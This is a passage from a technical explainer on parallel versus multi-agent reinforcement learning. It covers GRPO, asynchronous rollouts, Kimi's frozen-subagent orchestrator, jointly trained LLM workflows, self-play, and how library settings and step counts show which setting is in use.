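| Many workers generate answers for one trainer | None | One | Each answer, for its own correctness |
| An orchestrator calls fixed subagents | The orchestrator's results depend on subagents whose policies don't change | The orchestrator's | The orchestrator |
| Several roles train together | The reward, and often what each role reads | One for all roles, or one per role | Every role, usually for the team's result |
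| A model plays games against itself | Both players' positions and rewards | One for both sides | Each player, with opposite signs |

### Many workers, one trainer

Much of this training uses group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question, a checker gives each answer a reward, and the advantage of answer i is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

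If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as its baseline, whereas PPO usually uses a critic, which roughly doubles the memory needed for training.

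The answers in the group are not competing, even though their advantages always add up to zero and the advantage of each correct answer would fall from 1.73 to 1.29 if a third answer were correct. Each answer's reward depends only on its own text, and no answer can read or change another. The other rewards are used only to estimate how well the model usually does on that question.

A short calculation confirms this. Leave out the division by the standard deviation, so that answer i contributes ∇ log π(yᵢ) · (rᵢ − r̄), where yᵢ is its text and r̄ is the mean reward. The other answers enter only through r̄. They are independent of yᵢ, and ∇ log π(yᵢ) averages to zero, so their contribution averages to zero as well. What remains is:

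(1 − 1/G) ∇J

Here J is the expected reward of a single answer. With eight answers, the average update points in the same direction as the ordinary single-agent gradient and is seven-eighths as large. For right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation changes only how much weight each question gets. The group would have a coupled goal if an answer's reward itself depended on the other answers, for example through a bonus for being unlike them.

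The main difficulty is speed. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating answers takes 50% to 80% of training time. The longest 1% of answers are more than ten times as long as the median. If one answer in a hundred is that long, a batch of 128 has a 72% chance of containing at least one, and a synchronous trainer has to wait for it.

Asynchronous systems handle unfinished answers in several ways. Some discard them, which biases the training data towards short answers. AReaL, a system from 2025, interrupts them when new parameters arrive and continues them with the new policy, so several versions of the policy can contribute to one answer, as in SEED RL. The machines must then reprocess the earlier text, because their stored intermediate results were computed with the old parameters. DORA runs several versions of the policy side by side and finishes each answer with the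 version that started it, as in IMPALA.

DORA also limits staleness. An answer from version w can train version v only if:

v − w ≤ K

The system stops using its oldest version only after collecting all of that version's answers. Hu and colleagues prove that if each update changes the policy by a limited amount, the penalty from mismatched data in their bound on policy improvement grows at most linearly with K. This limits the harm stale data can do but doesn't guarantee that training finds a good policy.

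On public benchmarks, DORA generated answers up to 8.2 times faster than synchronous training and ran the whole training process up to 2.12 times faster, with similar learning. The overall gain is smaller because generation is only part of each training step. If generation takes 60% of the step's time, making it 8.2 times faster makes the whole step about 2.1 times faster. With a 560-billion-parameter model on thousands of processors, generation was up to 6.2 times faster.

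*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO fits asynchronous training badly, because a finished answer can't be used until the slowest answer in its group is ready, and it becomes more stale while it waits. Its method, SAO, generates one answer per question and returns to a learned value network for the baseline, as in actor-critic methods. SAO updates the value network twice for each policy update, because an inaccurate baseline would make the training signal from a single answer very noisy.

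SAO also has a strict off-policy correction. In the mathematics experiments, tokens whose importance ratio (new probability over old) fell outside the range from 0.7 to 6 had no effect on the update. PPO's usual rule is looser because, when the advantage is positive, it excludes tokens whose ratio is too high but not those whose ratio is too low. V-trace would cap a high ratio and still use the token.

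Hou and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion parameters. On the AIME 2025 mathematics test, ordinary GRPO reached 84.2% before its training collapsed at around step 160. GRPO with the stricter correction reached 93.5%, and SAO reached 97.3% and trained stably for about a thousand steps. Most of SAO's improvement over ordinary GRPO therefore came from the correction rather than from giving up groups. The 3.8-point difference between SAO and GRPO with the correction is about one question on a 30-question test, although the scores are averages over 16 runs. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, GRPO with the correction scored 27.0% and SAO scored 29.8%.

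Training a language model with many workers that answer questions independently is parallel reinforcement learning, because no worker affects the difficulty of another's questions, even if it stops. This training has the same staleness problem as Ape-X and IMPALA, in which workers generate data with outdated copies of the policy.

### An orchestrator with fixed subagents

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by Moonshot AI's Kimi Team, describes Agent Swarm, a system in which an orchestrator divides a task into parts and starts subagents to work on them simultaneously. Each subagent has its own context, meaning the text it can read, and returns only its results. According to Kimi's announcement, the system can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps.

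The training method is called Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning. "Parallel" here refers to subagents that work on different parts of one task at the same time, unlike A3C's parallel threads.

Only the orchestrator learns during this training. The subagents run on fixed checkpoints, saved at an intermediate stage of the policy's development, so they have already had other training. Their text doesn't enter the loss, and the orchestrator receives their results as observations. The Kimi Team starts with small subagents and later switches to larger ones. Moonshot kept the basic design for the next version, and Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm* help page sums it up as "Freeze the Players, Train Only the Coach".

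The Kimi Team had two reasons for not training everything together: unstable learning and the difficulty of assigning credit. A correct final answer doesn't show that every subagent did well, and a wrong one doesn't show that they all failed. Fixing the subagents avoids the question of how to reward them. The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The main term, r_perf, measures the quality of the final result. The term r_parallel rewards starting subagents, because an orchestrator can otherwise learn to do all the work itself. Since r_parallel also rewards starting subagents that have nothing useful to do, r_finish rewards completed subtasks. The weights on these two terms, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, so that only the quality of the result is rewarded by the end.

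Training also limits the number of "critical steps". At each stage, this count adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of its slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σₜ (main steps at stage t + largest number of subagent steps at stage t)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which then take 10, 12 and 40 steps. The total is 63 steps, but only 41 are critical. Dividing the longest job evenly between two subagents would reduce the critical steps to 21. Adding a subagent for an unrelated five-step job would not reduce them.

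During training, the fixed subagents belong to the environment. The probability of each possible reply to the orchestrator's instructions depends on the subagent's parameters and tools. If these stay the same, so does the probability, and the orchestrator faces an MDP in which each subagent is an unusually elaborate tool. With fixed parameters, the feedback from subagents is mostly just random, although the Kimi Team calls it "non-stationary". The clearest exception is the switch from small subagents to large ones, which gives the orchestrator a new environment.

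Agent Swarm is a multi-agent system when it runs, but its orchestrator learns by single-agent reinforcement learning. Each subagent makes plans and decisions using information that the orchestrator lacks, so it resembles a teammate more than a search engine. If two subagents edit the same file, each can spoil the other's work, which makes them coupled agents in a Markov game. But the subagents don't learn from the outcome, so the orchestrator doesn't have to adapt to changes in their policies during training. The scripted bots in IMPALA's laser tag games didn't learn either.

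The classification would change if the trainers regularly replaced the subagents with copies of the latest orchestrator. Each update would then alter the orchestrator's future environment, as in self-play. Replacing the subagents rarely would make training a series of MDPs, and replacing them after every update would make it joint training.

An orchestrator trained this way learns what works with particular subagents. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators, with subagents drawn from a common pool of models by other developers. K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time by working in parallel. On the benchmark's web search task, K2.5 scored 12.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 38.7. Unfamiliar subagents could explain part of K2.5's weaker results. However, the orchestrators also couldn't use tools themselves or see the whole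 task, so the benchmark doesn't isolate the cause.

In the Kimi Team's own tests, the swarm beat K2.5 working alone. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 78.4%. But K2.5 alone reached 74.9% when it cleared old material from its context, so most of the gain may come from managing the context. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, the score rose from 72.7% to 79.0%, and the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. These tests show the value of delegation, but they don't compare a trained orchestrator with an untrained one.

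Many products use subagents, but that doesn't show how their models were trained. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls Kimi's system the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run several agents at once, but the public material Zhang examined doesn't show whether either company trains the agents to coordinate.

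The learner can also be the subagent. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes a method called s3 that trains a search subagent to serve a fixed main model. The reward is the main model's accuracy with the documents the subagent found, minus its accuracy with documents from a basic search. Here the main model is part of the subagent's environment.

### Several roles that learn together

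If an orchestrator and its subagents both learn, each has to adapt to changes in the other's behavior. Changes in the orchestrator's behavior affect which tasks the subagents receive, and changes in the subagents' behavior affect what a given instruction achieves.

GRPO needs some adjustment for this, because its baseline makes sense only for answers to the same prompt. If one model writes a solution, another criticises it and the first revises it, each attempt has different text before the revision. Comparing the revisions would then mix the quality of each with the luck of its starting point. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises several solutions. AT-GRPO forms groups by agent and turn, while Dr. MAS normalises the advantages separately for each agent. M-GRPO trains separate models for the leader and the subagents, and duplicates or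 drops subagent records to keep their number fixed. MAPoRL trains several agents in the same role, each with its own adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a fixed model.

Zeng and colleagues also ran a broad comparison of their own. They trained versions of the Qwen3 model with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, using three workflows:

- In Eval-Opt, a generator writes an answer and an evaluator accepts it or sends it back with comments, for up to three attempts in mathematics.
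- In Voting, three voters answer separately and an aggregator produces the final answer.
- In Orch-Workers, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers follow it separately, and a synthesiser writes the final answer.

Every role receives the same reward, 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The voters can't affect one another's text, but they share a reward, like the Mars rovers with independent transitions. In Eval-Opt, each role's output also changes what the other reads next.

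Zeng and colleagues trained each workflow once with one adapter for all roles and once with a separate adapter for each type of role, for a total of 36 runs. Training improved every workflow. With separate adapters, it raised the mathematics score of Eval-Opt with the 1.7-billion-parameter model from 28.7% to 57.6%. But ordinary single-agent training also raised the same model's score from 25.9% to 49.9%. The table shows how many percentage points the workflows with separate adapters scored above or below one answer from a model trained alone.

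| Workflow | Maths, 0.6B | Maths, 1.7B | Maths, 4B | Code, 0.6B | Code, 1.7B | Code, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eval-Opt | +8.2 | +7.6 | +8.6 | +3.5 | +3.3 | −3.0 |
| Voting | −2.8 | +1.0 | +1.6 | +1.3 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| Orch-Workers | +4.7 | +5.5 | +1.4 | +4.1 | +2.4 | +0.3 |

Part of any lead that a jointly trained workflow has over a model trained alone comes from the workflow itself, since three attempts usually produce a better result than one. Zeng and colleagues therefore put the model trained alone into every role of each workflow, without joint training. This matched or beat the jointly trained versions of Voting and Orch-Workers on both tasks. Only jointly trained Eval-Opt with separate adapters did better than the same workflow using the model trained alone, at every model size in mathematics and at the two smaller sizes in programming.

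Eval-Opt improved because its roles adapted to each other. Answers in mathematics were limited to 5,120 tokens, and many first attempts reached the limit before finishing. The evaluator learned to send these back, and the generator learned to finish early mainly when it was likely to be right and otherwise to complete the work on a later turn. Training a model alone gave it no incentive to learn this joint behaviour, which is also partly a way around the token limit. At the two larger sizes, a model trained alone closed most of the gap when it could write one longer answer, of 10,240 tokens at 1.7 billion parameters and 15,360 at 4 billion.

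Voters learned less than a model trained alone, and the shared reward explains only part of this. Under the shared reward, a voter that answers wrongly still earns the full reward if the aggregator picks a correct answer. But when Zeng and colleagues rewarded each voter for its own answer, so that its reward no longer depended on the other voters, the voters still learned less than the model trained alone.

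Separate adapters usually learned faster and reached a higher peak than a shared one. Under a shared policy, the training method averages the loss over the tokens of each output, so each token in a 50-token verdict counts 100 times as much as a token in a 5,000-token solution. In mathematics, the decision-making roles, which write short outputs, dominated the shared gradient, while the problem-solving roles improved slowly. When Zeng and colleagues reweighted the loss by length in one Voting run, the shared policy learned almost as fast as the separate ones.

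With separate adapters, accuracy in mathematics fell after its peak in Voting and Orch-Workers at the two larger model sizes. The three voters use one adapter, and each voter's data triggers an update, so the voters' policy changes three times for every change to the aggregator's. Merging the three updates into one delayed the decline. Shared policies mostly stayed near their peak, so whether shared or separate policies work better can depend on how long training lasts. In AT-GRPO's experiments, the answer also depended on the task and model size.

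Zeng and colleagues trained each configuration only once, using one family of small models and no tools, so small differences between runs mean little. The runs also used different amounts of computation. Still, the comparison with a single-agent model in every role is a strong test, and it shows that a trained workflow can improve greatly without gaining anything from training its roles together.

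*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* approaches the same question through theory, by counting the samples that each kind of training needs. It divides a text into K sections and gives each to a separate agent. In the independent case, the total reward is:

R = (1/K) Σᵢ rᵢ(x, yᵢ)

Here x is the prompt and yᵢ is agent i's section. The number of samples needed then depends mainly on the hardest section, which favours separate agents. If the reward for a section also depends on earlier ones, the difficulties add up and the advantage shrinks. In the independent case, no agent's reward depends on what another agent writes, so by the coupling test the theory's best case for "multi-agent" learning is a set of separate problems. Zeng and colleagues found the largest benefit where two roles responded to each other. Their result and the theory can both hold, because they measured final accuracy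 and the theory is about the amount of data needed.

### Credit for subagents

Agents that search the web take many steps, which makes it harder to tell which steps deserve the reward. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, studied this problem with a method called LEAD-RL. A main agent and its subagents share one policy but receive different instructions. For each question, the system runs four complete attempts and uses the GRPO formula to calculate a team advantage for each attempt. The main agent always receives this advantage.

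For each subagent, another language model reads its report and the correct answer to the question, then labels the report helpful, neutral or harmful. The label determines how much of the team advantage A the subagent receives:

- helpful: max(A, 0)
- neutral: A
- harmful: min(A, 0)

If one of the four attempts succeeds, its team advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. A helpful report in a failed attempt receives 0 instead of −0.58, so the subagent isn't penalised for the main agent's mistake. A misleading report in the successful attempt receives 0 instead of 1.73. The method then scales these values so that an attempt with many subagents doesn't dominate the update.

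In practice, the labels work much like a bonus, although Wu and colleagues say that they filter the team's reward and don't add a new one. Suppose a report's label has no connection with whether the attempt succeeds. Before scaling, helpful reports in the example would still receive an average of 0.25 × 1.73 = 0.43, and harmful ones −0.43. The subagents would learn to write reports that the judge considers helpful, even though these didn't improve the final answer. That may be sensible, but it makes the method depend on the judge.

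The main experiment compared four versions of a 124-billion-parameter model on BrowseComp. All the reinforcement learning runs started from the supervised version, which had learned from examples.

| Training | Accuracy | Critical steps per question | Reports judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 72.5% | 403 | 12.9% |
| Main agent only, subagents fixed | 70.4% | 422 | 11.2% |
| Both, with the same team advantage | 71.0% | 323 | 13.8% |
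| Both, with LEAD-RL | 73.5% | 244 | 9.9% |

The accuracy differences are small. LEAD-RL gained only 1 point over its starting version, less than the standard error of about 1.2 points for a score near 73% on BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. The reduction in critical steps is much larger. LEAD-RL took 39.5% fewer than its starting version and 24.5% fewer than training that gave every agent the same advantage. This reduction is also better evidence than the fall in harmful reports, because the training directly targeted the judge's labels.

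Training only the main agent made the system slightly worse here, but this doesn't show that Moonshot was wrong to fix its subagents, because K2.5 is far larger and its orchestrator received extra rewards for parallel work early in training. The result does raise a problem with fixed subagents, which Wu and colleagues also point out. If the developers later give the subagents the improved orchestrator's parameters, the orchestrator will work with subagents that differ from those it learned to manage.

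The same study shows that giving a model subagents doesn't always help. Before any of this training, the model scored 59.0% alone and 58.0% with subagents. After supervised training and LEAD-RL, it scored 66.5% alone and 73.5% with subagents. Some larger models benefited from subagents without such training. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, rose from 67.4% alone to 75.3% with them.

### Language models that play each other

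Coupling is strongest when one player's gain is the other's loss. SPIRAL, a 2025 method, trains a language model by having it play both sides of two-player zero-sum games, such as tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker with three cards. On each turn, the model reads the state of the game, reasons in text and makes a move, which changes the position the other player faces. The prompt tells the model which side it is playing, so one network can learn a different strategy for each.

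All the experience goes to one learner, but averaging the rewards over both players would give a poor baseline. In a zero-sum game that average is always zero, even if one side has an advantage. In tic-tac-toe between random players, the first player wins 58.5% of games and loses 28.8%, which gives an average reward of about 0.3. With a baseline of zero, the first player's moves get positive credit more often than not, even when they are random. SPIRAL keeps a separate average for each side of each game:

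A = r − b(game, side)

In the example, a win has an advantage of 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second, while a draw has −0.3 for the first and 0.3 for the second. A shared baseline would give the same update on average, but separate baselines reduce the noise. GRPO's group average likewise reduces the noise from differences in question difficulty. Even with a good baseline, the opponent keeps changing, so the model can still cycle between strategies.

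"Self-play" can also describe language models whose goals are only partly opposed. In Absolute Zero, another method from 2025, one model both sets programming problems and solves them. If p is the solver's average success rate on a problem, the reward for setting it is:

1 − p if 0 < p < 1, and 0 if p is 0 or 1

A problem that the model solves a quarter of the time earns the setter 0.75, while an impossible one earns nothing for either role. The setter therefore benefits from problems that are difficult but solvable. As the solver improves, the same problem earns the setter less, so the setter has to find harder ones. Each role affects the other's reward even though both use the same parameters. Zhang's survey also lists safety training in which one model attacks and another defends.

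Methods like SPIRAL are usually meant to improve reasoning in general, including on mathematics problems, which have no opponent. A higher mathematics score would show that the games were useful practice, but it wouldn't measure how well the model plays, because a policy trained only against versions of itself can still lose to an opponent with an unfamiliar strategy.

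## How can code and reported figures show which setting is in use?

A paper that mentions "64 agents" may not make clear whether those agents ever interacted, but its training code usually does. The reported results also help, because researchers measure faster training and better play differently.

### What the interfaces reveal

The Farama Foundation maintains both Gymnasium, a standard library for single-agent environments, and PettingZoo. Gymnasium runs environments in parallel through a vector environment, which *Source code for gymnasium.vector.vector_env* defines as "multiple independent copies of the same environment". The training loop sends one action to each copy and gets back an array with one reward per copy.

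PettingZoo also has a "parallel" interface, but there the word means that several agents in one environment act at the same time. The Farama Foundation's *Parallel API* uses dictionaries to label each action, observation and reward with an agent's name. The Farama Foundation provides a separate interface for turn-based games.

In simplified code, the two loops look like this:

```
# Gymnasium: three copies, one policy
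envs = make_copies("CartPole", 3)
obs = envs.reset()
repeat:
    actions = [policy(obs[i]) for i in 0, 1, 2]
    obs, rewards = envs.step(actions)
    # rewards[i] depends only on what happened in copy i
    update(policy, experience from all copies)

# PettingZoo: one game, several agents
env = make_game("Pistonball")
obs = env.reset()
while env.agents:
    actions = {k: policy_for(k)(obs[k]) for k in env.agents}
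    obs, rewards = env.step(actions)
    # rewards[k] can depend on every agent's action
    update(each policy, experience of its own agents)
```

Multi-agent loops and parallel single-learner loops both send several actions and receive several rewards at each step. Their action spaces can also match. For three copies of CartPole, Gymnasium combines the three left-or-right choices into a space with eight combinations, the same number as for three agents with two actions each. The difference is in the step function. Each pole's motion in the CartPole copies depends only on its own cart, whereas one agent's action in a multi-agent environment can affect what happens to the others.

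RLlib is built on Ray, a framework for running programs on many machines. Ray's *Multi-agent environments* explains that agent A's action can give agent B a reward, or remove B from the episode, even when B isn't acting. An action in one copy of a Gymnasium environment can't do either of these things to an agent in another copy.

RLlib has separate settings for the amount of computation and for the agents. The first three settings in this table come from Ray's *RLlib scaling guide* and the last two from Ray's *Algorithm Configuration API*.

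| Setting | What it controls | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| `num_env_runners` | Processes that collect experience | Nothing about coupling |
| `num_envs_per_env_runner` | Copies of the environment in each process | Nothing about coupling |
| `num_learners` | Processes that compute updates | Nothing about coupling |
| `policy_mapping_fn` | Which policy acts for each agent | How many agents share a policy |
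| `policies_to_train` | Which policies change during training | Whether the other agents are frozen |

The guide's examples use four environment runners, ten environment copies per runner and two learners. Together, these values would give 40 copies and two processes updating the policy, but a single-agent task would still have one agent and one policy. If `policies_to_train` lists only one policy and the others never change, that policy is trained in a fixed environment, like Kimi's orchestrator with frozen subagents.

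The number of agents in the code can also change while the game stays the same. RLlib can group several agents into one, which then chooses a tuple of actions and receives the sum of their rewards. The library requires this grouping for QMIX, whose agents still act separately.

Many programs run several copies of an environment, each with several agents. PyTorch's *Multi-agent Environments*, part of the TorchRL documentation, gives an example whose actions have the shape [3, 5, 2], for three copies, five agents in each and two numbers per action. An agent can affect others in its own copy but not those in the other two. The flag that marks the end of an episode has the shape [3, 1] because all five agents in a copy finish together. AgileRL's *Petting Zoo Async Vector Environment* likewise runs several copies of a PettingZoo game. RLlib cannot yet put several copies of a multi-agent game in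 one environment runner, so users who want more copies have to add runners.

The choice of interface is good evidence of the setting but not proof, because someone could write a PettingZoo environment in which five agents balance five separate poles, or a Gymnasium environment with a learning opponent hidden inside its step function. A direct test is to run the environment twice from the same saved state with the same random numbers, changing only one agent's actions. If another agent's observations or rewards differ between the runs, the first agent has affected it.

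This test has two weaknesses. If all the agents draw from one random number generator, changing one agent's action can change the random numbers the others get, even if the agents don't interact. Finding no difference also doesn't rule out coupling, since two robots that start far apart may need many steps to meet.

### Thousands of robots that cannot touch

Some simulators hold thousands of robots in what looks like one shared world. *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) describes NVIDIA's simulator for training robots on a GPU. The simulator can run tens of thousands of copies of an environment at once, and it puts them all in a single physics scene because a GPU needs thousands of objects to keep it busy. Contact filtering makes the physics engine ignore contact between bodies from different copies, so robots from different copies could pass through each other.

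These robots share a program, a GPU and a set of coordinates, but no robot's actions affect another's transitions or rewards. By the coupling test, this is parallel reinforcement learning. (The simulator also adds another meaning of "actor", which here is any physical object made of connected bodies, including a table. In Ray, an actor is a process, so even RLlib's learners are actors.)

In Isaac Lab, which *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes as Isaac Gym's successor, the separation between parallel copies can depend on the `filter_collisions` setting. It is on by default in *Source code for isaaclab.scene.interactive_scene_cfg*, and turning it off lets robots from different copies collide. Automatic filtering also requires a second setting, which gives every copy the same physical objects. Users who turn that second setting off to vary the objects have to call the filter themselves. If they forget,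 and the robots can reach one another, the parallel copies become a Markov game.

The same file gives an example with two robots in each environment. With 4,096 environments there would be 8,192 robots, and each could touch only the other robot in its environment. If each robot chooses its own actions, these are 4,096 copies of a two-agent problem. If one network observes both robots and controls all their joints, it is a single-agent problem with two bodies.

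Unity ML-Agents, a toolkit for training agents in the Unity game engine, has a similar feature. Unity's *Class TrainingAreaReplicator* lists settings for the number of copies of a training area and the distance between them. Unity's *Learning Environment Design Agents* notes that several agents can use the same policy, so a scene with twenty areas may show twenty agents learning together. If each area has one agent and the areas do not interact, there is one decision-maker per area and the copies only provide more data.

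Spacing training areas apart is less reliable than using a contact filter, because a ball that rolls out of one area could hit something in the next. In *Using multiple training areas*, MrOCW (2021) asked on Unity's forum whether extra areas would affect what the agents' cameras saw. They can if a neighbouring area is in view, because one agent's movements then change another's observations, even if a contact filter prevents collisions.

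### Measuring faster training

Parallel learning aims to produce a good policy sooner, so its main measures are steps per second, elapsed time, speedup per worker and total experience. These can give different impressions of the same system. Suppose that one worker and sixteen workers both train until they reach the same score on the same task:

| | 1 worker | 16 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per second, all workers | 1,000 | 14,000 |
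| Steps needed to reach the score | 36 million | 42 million |
| Elapsed time | 10 hours | 50 minutes |

The system collects experience 14 times faster but reaches the score only 12 times faster, because it needs 17% more steps. A speedup of 12 with 16 workers is an efficiency of 75%. A paper that reported only steps per second would overstate the speedup, while reporting only total steps would make the system look worse than a single worker.

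The linear speedup that Gymnasium's documentation mentions for vector environments is in steps per second, and even that depends on the settings. By default, RLlib steps the environment copies within a runner one after another and batches only the network's choice of actions. If the simulator is the slow part, adding copies to a runner helps little until the user switches on asynchronous stepping.

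A reader comparing systems also needs to know what hardware each one used. Makoviychuk and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to turn a cube, repeating an experiment by OpenAI. Training a policy without memory took them about 1 hour on one GPU, compared with 30 hours for OpenAI, a speedup of about 30 times. Training a policy with memory took about 6 hours, compared with 17, a speedup of about 3 times. OpenAI had used 6,144 processor cores and eight GPUs, so the saving in hardware was large in both cases. However, neither figure is a speedup per worker, because the simulator and the hardware both changed.

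### Measuring play against others

The time needed to reach a score is a useful measure only if the score means the same thing throughout training. In a game, this requires the other players to stay fixed. Researchers therefore test a finished policy against a fixed set of opponents or partners, preferably including some it never met in training, and against an opponent trained to beat it.

Rock-paper-scissors, which Ray uses as an example environment, is small enough to work out by hand. A win earns 1 point, a loss costs 1 and a draw earns nothing. Suppose a policy plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, whatever happened before. Its average reward per move is:

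| Opponent | Policy's average reward |
|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0 |
| Always rock | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Always scissors | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 |
| Always paper | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 |

In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of player 1's policy π is:

v − min over π′ of G₁(π, π′)

Here G₁ is player 1's expected return when the opponent plays π′, and v is the return that player 1 could guarantee with an equilibrium policy. In rock-paper-scissors v is 0. The worst opponent for this policy always plays paper, so the policy's exploitability is 0 − (−0.3) = 0.3 per move. Ray's version of the game lasts ten moves, so this opponent would win by 3 points on average. A policy that plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each has an exploitability of 0.

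A policy's average score depends on which opponents it is tested against. Against only the rock and scissors players, this policy would average 0.15 and look strong. Against all three fixed players, it would average 0, the same as the equilibrium policy. Exploitability depends on the worst case, so it shows a weakness that neither average does. But it doesn't measure how well a policy takes advantage of weak opponents. Against someone who always plays scissors, this policy averages 0.2, while the equilibrium policy averages 0.

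In large games, computing the worst opponent exactly is usually impractical, so researchers can freeze the policy and train a challenger against it, as Littman did with the soccer players. The challenger's gain is a lower bound on exploitability, because a better challenger might gain more. A low figure may therefore mean the policy is hard to beat or the challenger learned badly. Some papers also add the two players' exploitabilities while others average them, so if both players use the policy above, the reported figure could be 0.6 or 0.3.

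The corresponding test for a team is to pair its agents with partners they didn't train with. In the matching game, where two agents earn 1 point for choosing the same action, one training run may produce a pair that always chooses A and another a pair that always chooses B. Each pair scores 1, but an agent from one pair scores 0 with a partner from the other. If training is equally likely to produce either kind of pair, an agent scores 0.5 on average with a partner from a new run, the same as with a partner that chooses at random.

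### When a rising reward isn't progress

In single-agent training on a fixed task, a lasting rise in average reward means that the policy has become better at that task. In self-play, the same rise may show only that the policy has learned to beat its current opponent. For example, rock-paper-scissors training could freeze the current policy, train a successor to beat it, and repeat. If the original policy always plays rock, the first successor always plays paper, the second scissors, and the third rock. The reward climbs from 0 to 1 in each round, yet after three rounds training has returned to the original policy, and every version has had an exploitability of 1. Plotting results against a fixed group of old versions would reveal the cycle.

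A rising team reward is more informative. In the matching game, the rise from 0.5 to 1 is a real improvement if the trained agents will always work together, but it is not evidence that they can cooperate with other partners, such as people.

### What counts as a step?

Sample counts are easy to confuse when each environment has several agents. If TorchRL's example, with three copies and five agents in each, runs for a million rounds, the same run has at least three possible totals:

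| Unit | Total |
|---|---|
| Rounds, in which every copy moves forward once | 1 million |
| Environment steps, added over copies | 3 million |
| Agent steps, added over copies and agents | 15 million |

Suppose one paper reports 15 million agent steps and another reports 3 million environment steps for the same amount of training. A reader who takes both figures as "samples" would conclude that the second method learns five times as efficiently.

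The major libraries count steps differently. RLlib can measure the size of a multi-agent batch in either `env_steps` or `agent_steps`. If five agents all act at every step, a batch of 4,000 environment steps contains 20,000 agent steps, while a batch of 4,000 agent steps covers 800 environment steps. In Unity's *Training Configuration File*, the step count is the total across all parallel environments and all agents with the same behavior name, a label that links them to a policy. With the default limit of 500,000 steps, fifteen such agents would each take about 33,000 steps before training stopped.

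Environment steps measure how much simulation a method needed. Agent steps measure how much data a shared network received, but if the five agents have separate networks, each learns from only 3 million of the 15 million steps. The five records from one moment are also rarely independent. For example, if the team receives one reward, a single lucky event appears in all five. In a turn-based game such as tic-tac-toe, only one player acts at each environment step, so the two totals are equal and each player has about half the data.

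A reported step count may also refer to the simulator's physics updates rather than the agent's decisions. In a Unity forum thread, *what are steps exactly*, one reply describes an agent that decides once every five physics updates. An episode of 3,000 updates then contains 600 decisions. Atari papers have the same problem when they count frames, since an action usually lasts four frames. To compare two papers, a reader needs the number of environment steps, the number of agents acting at each step, and the number of frames or physics updates per decision.
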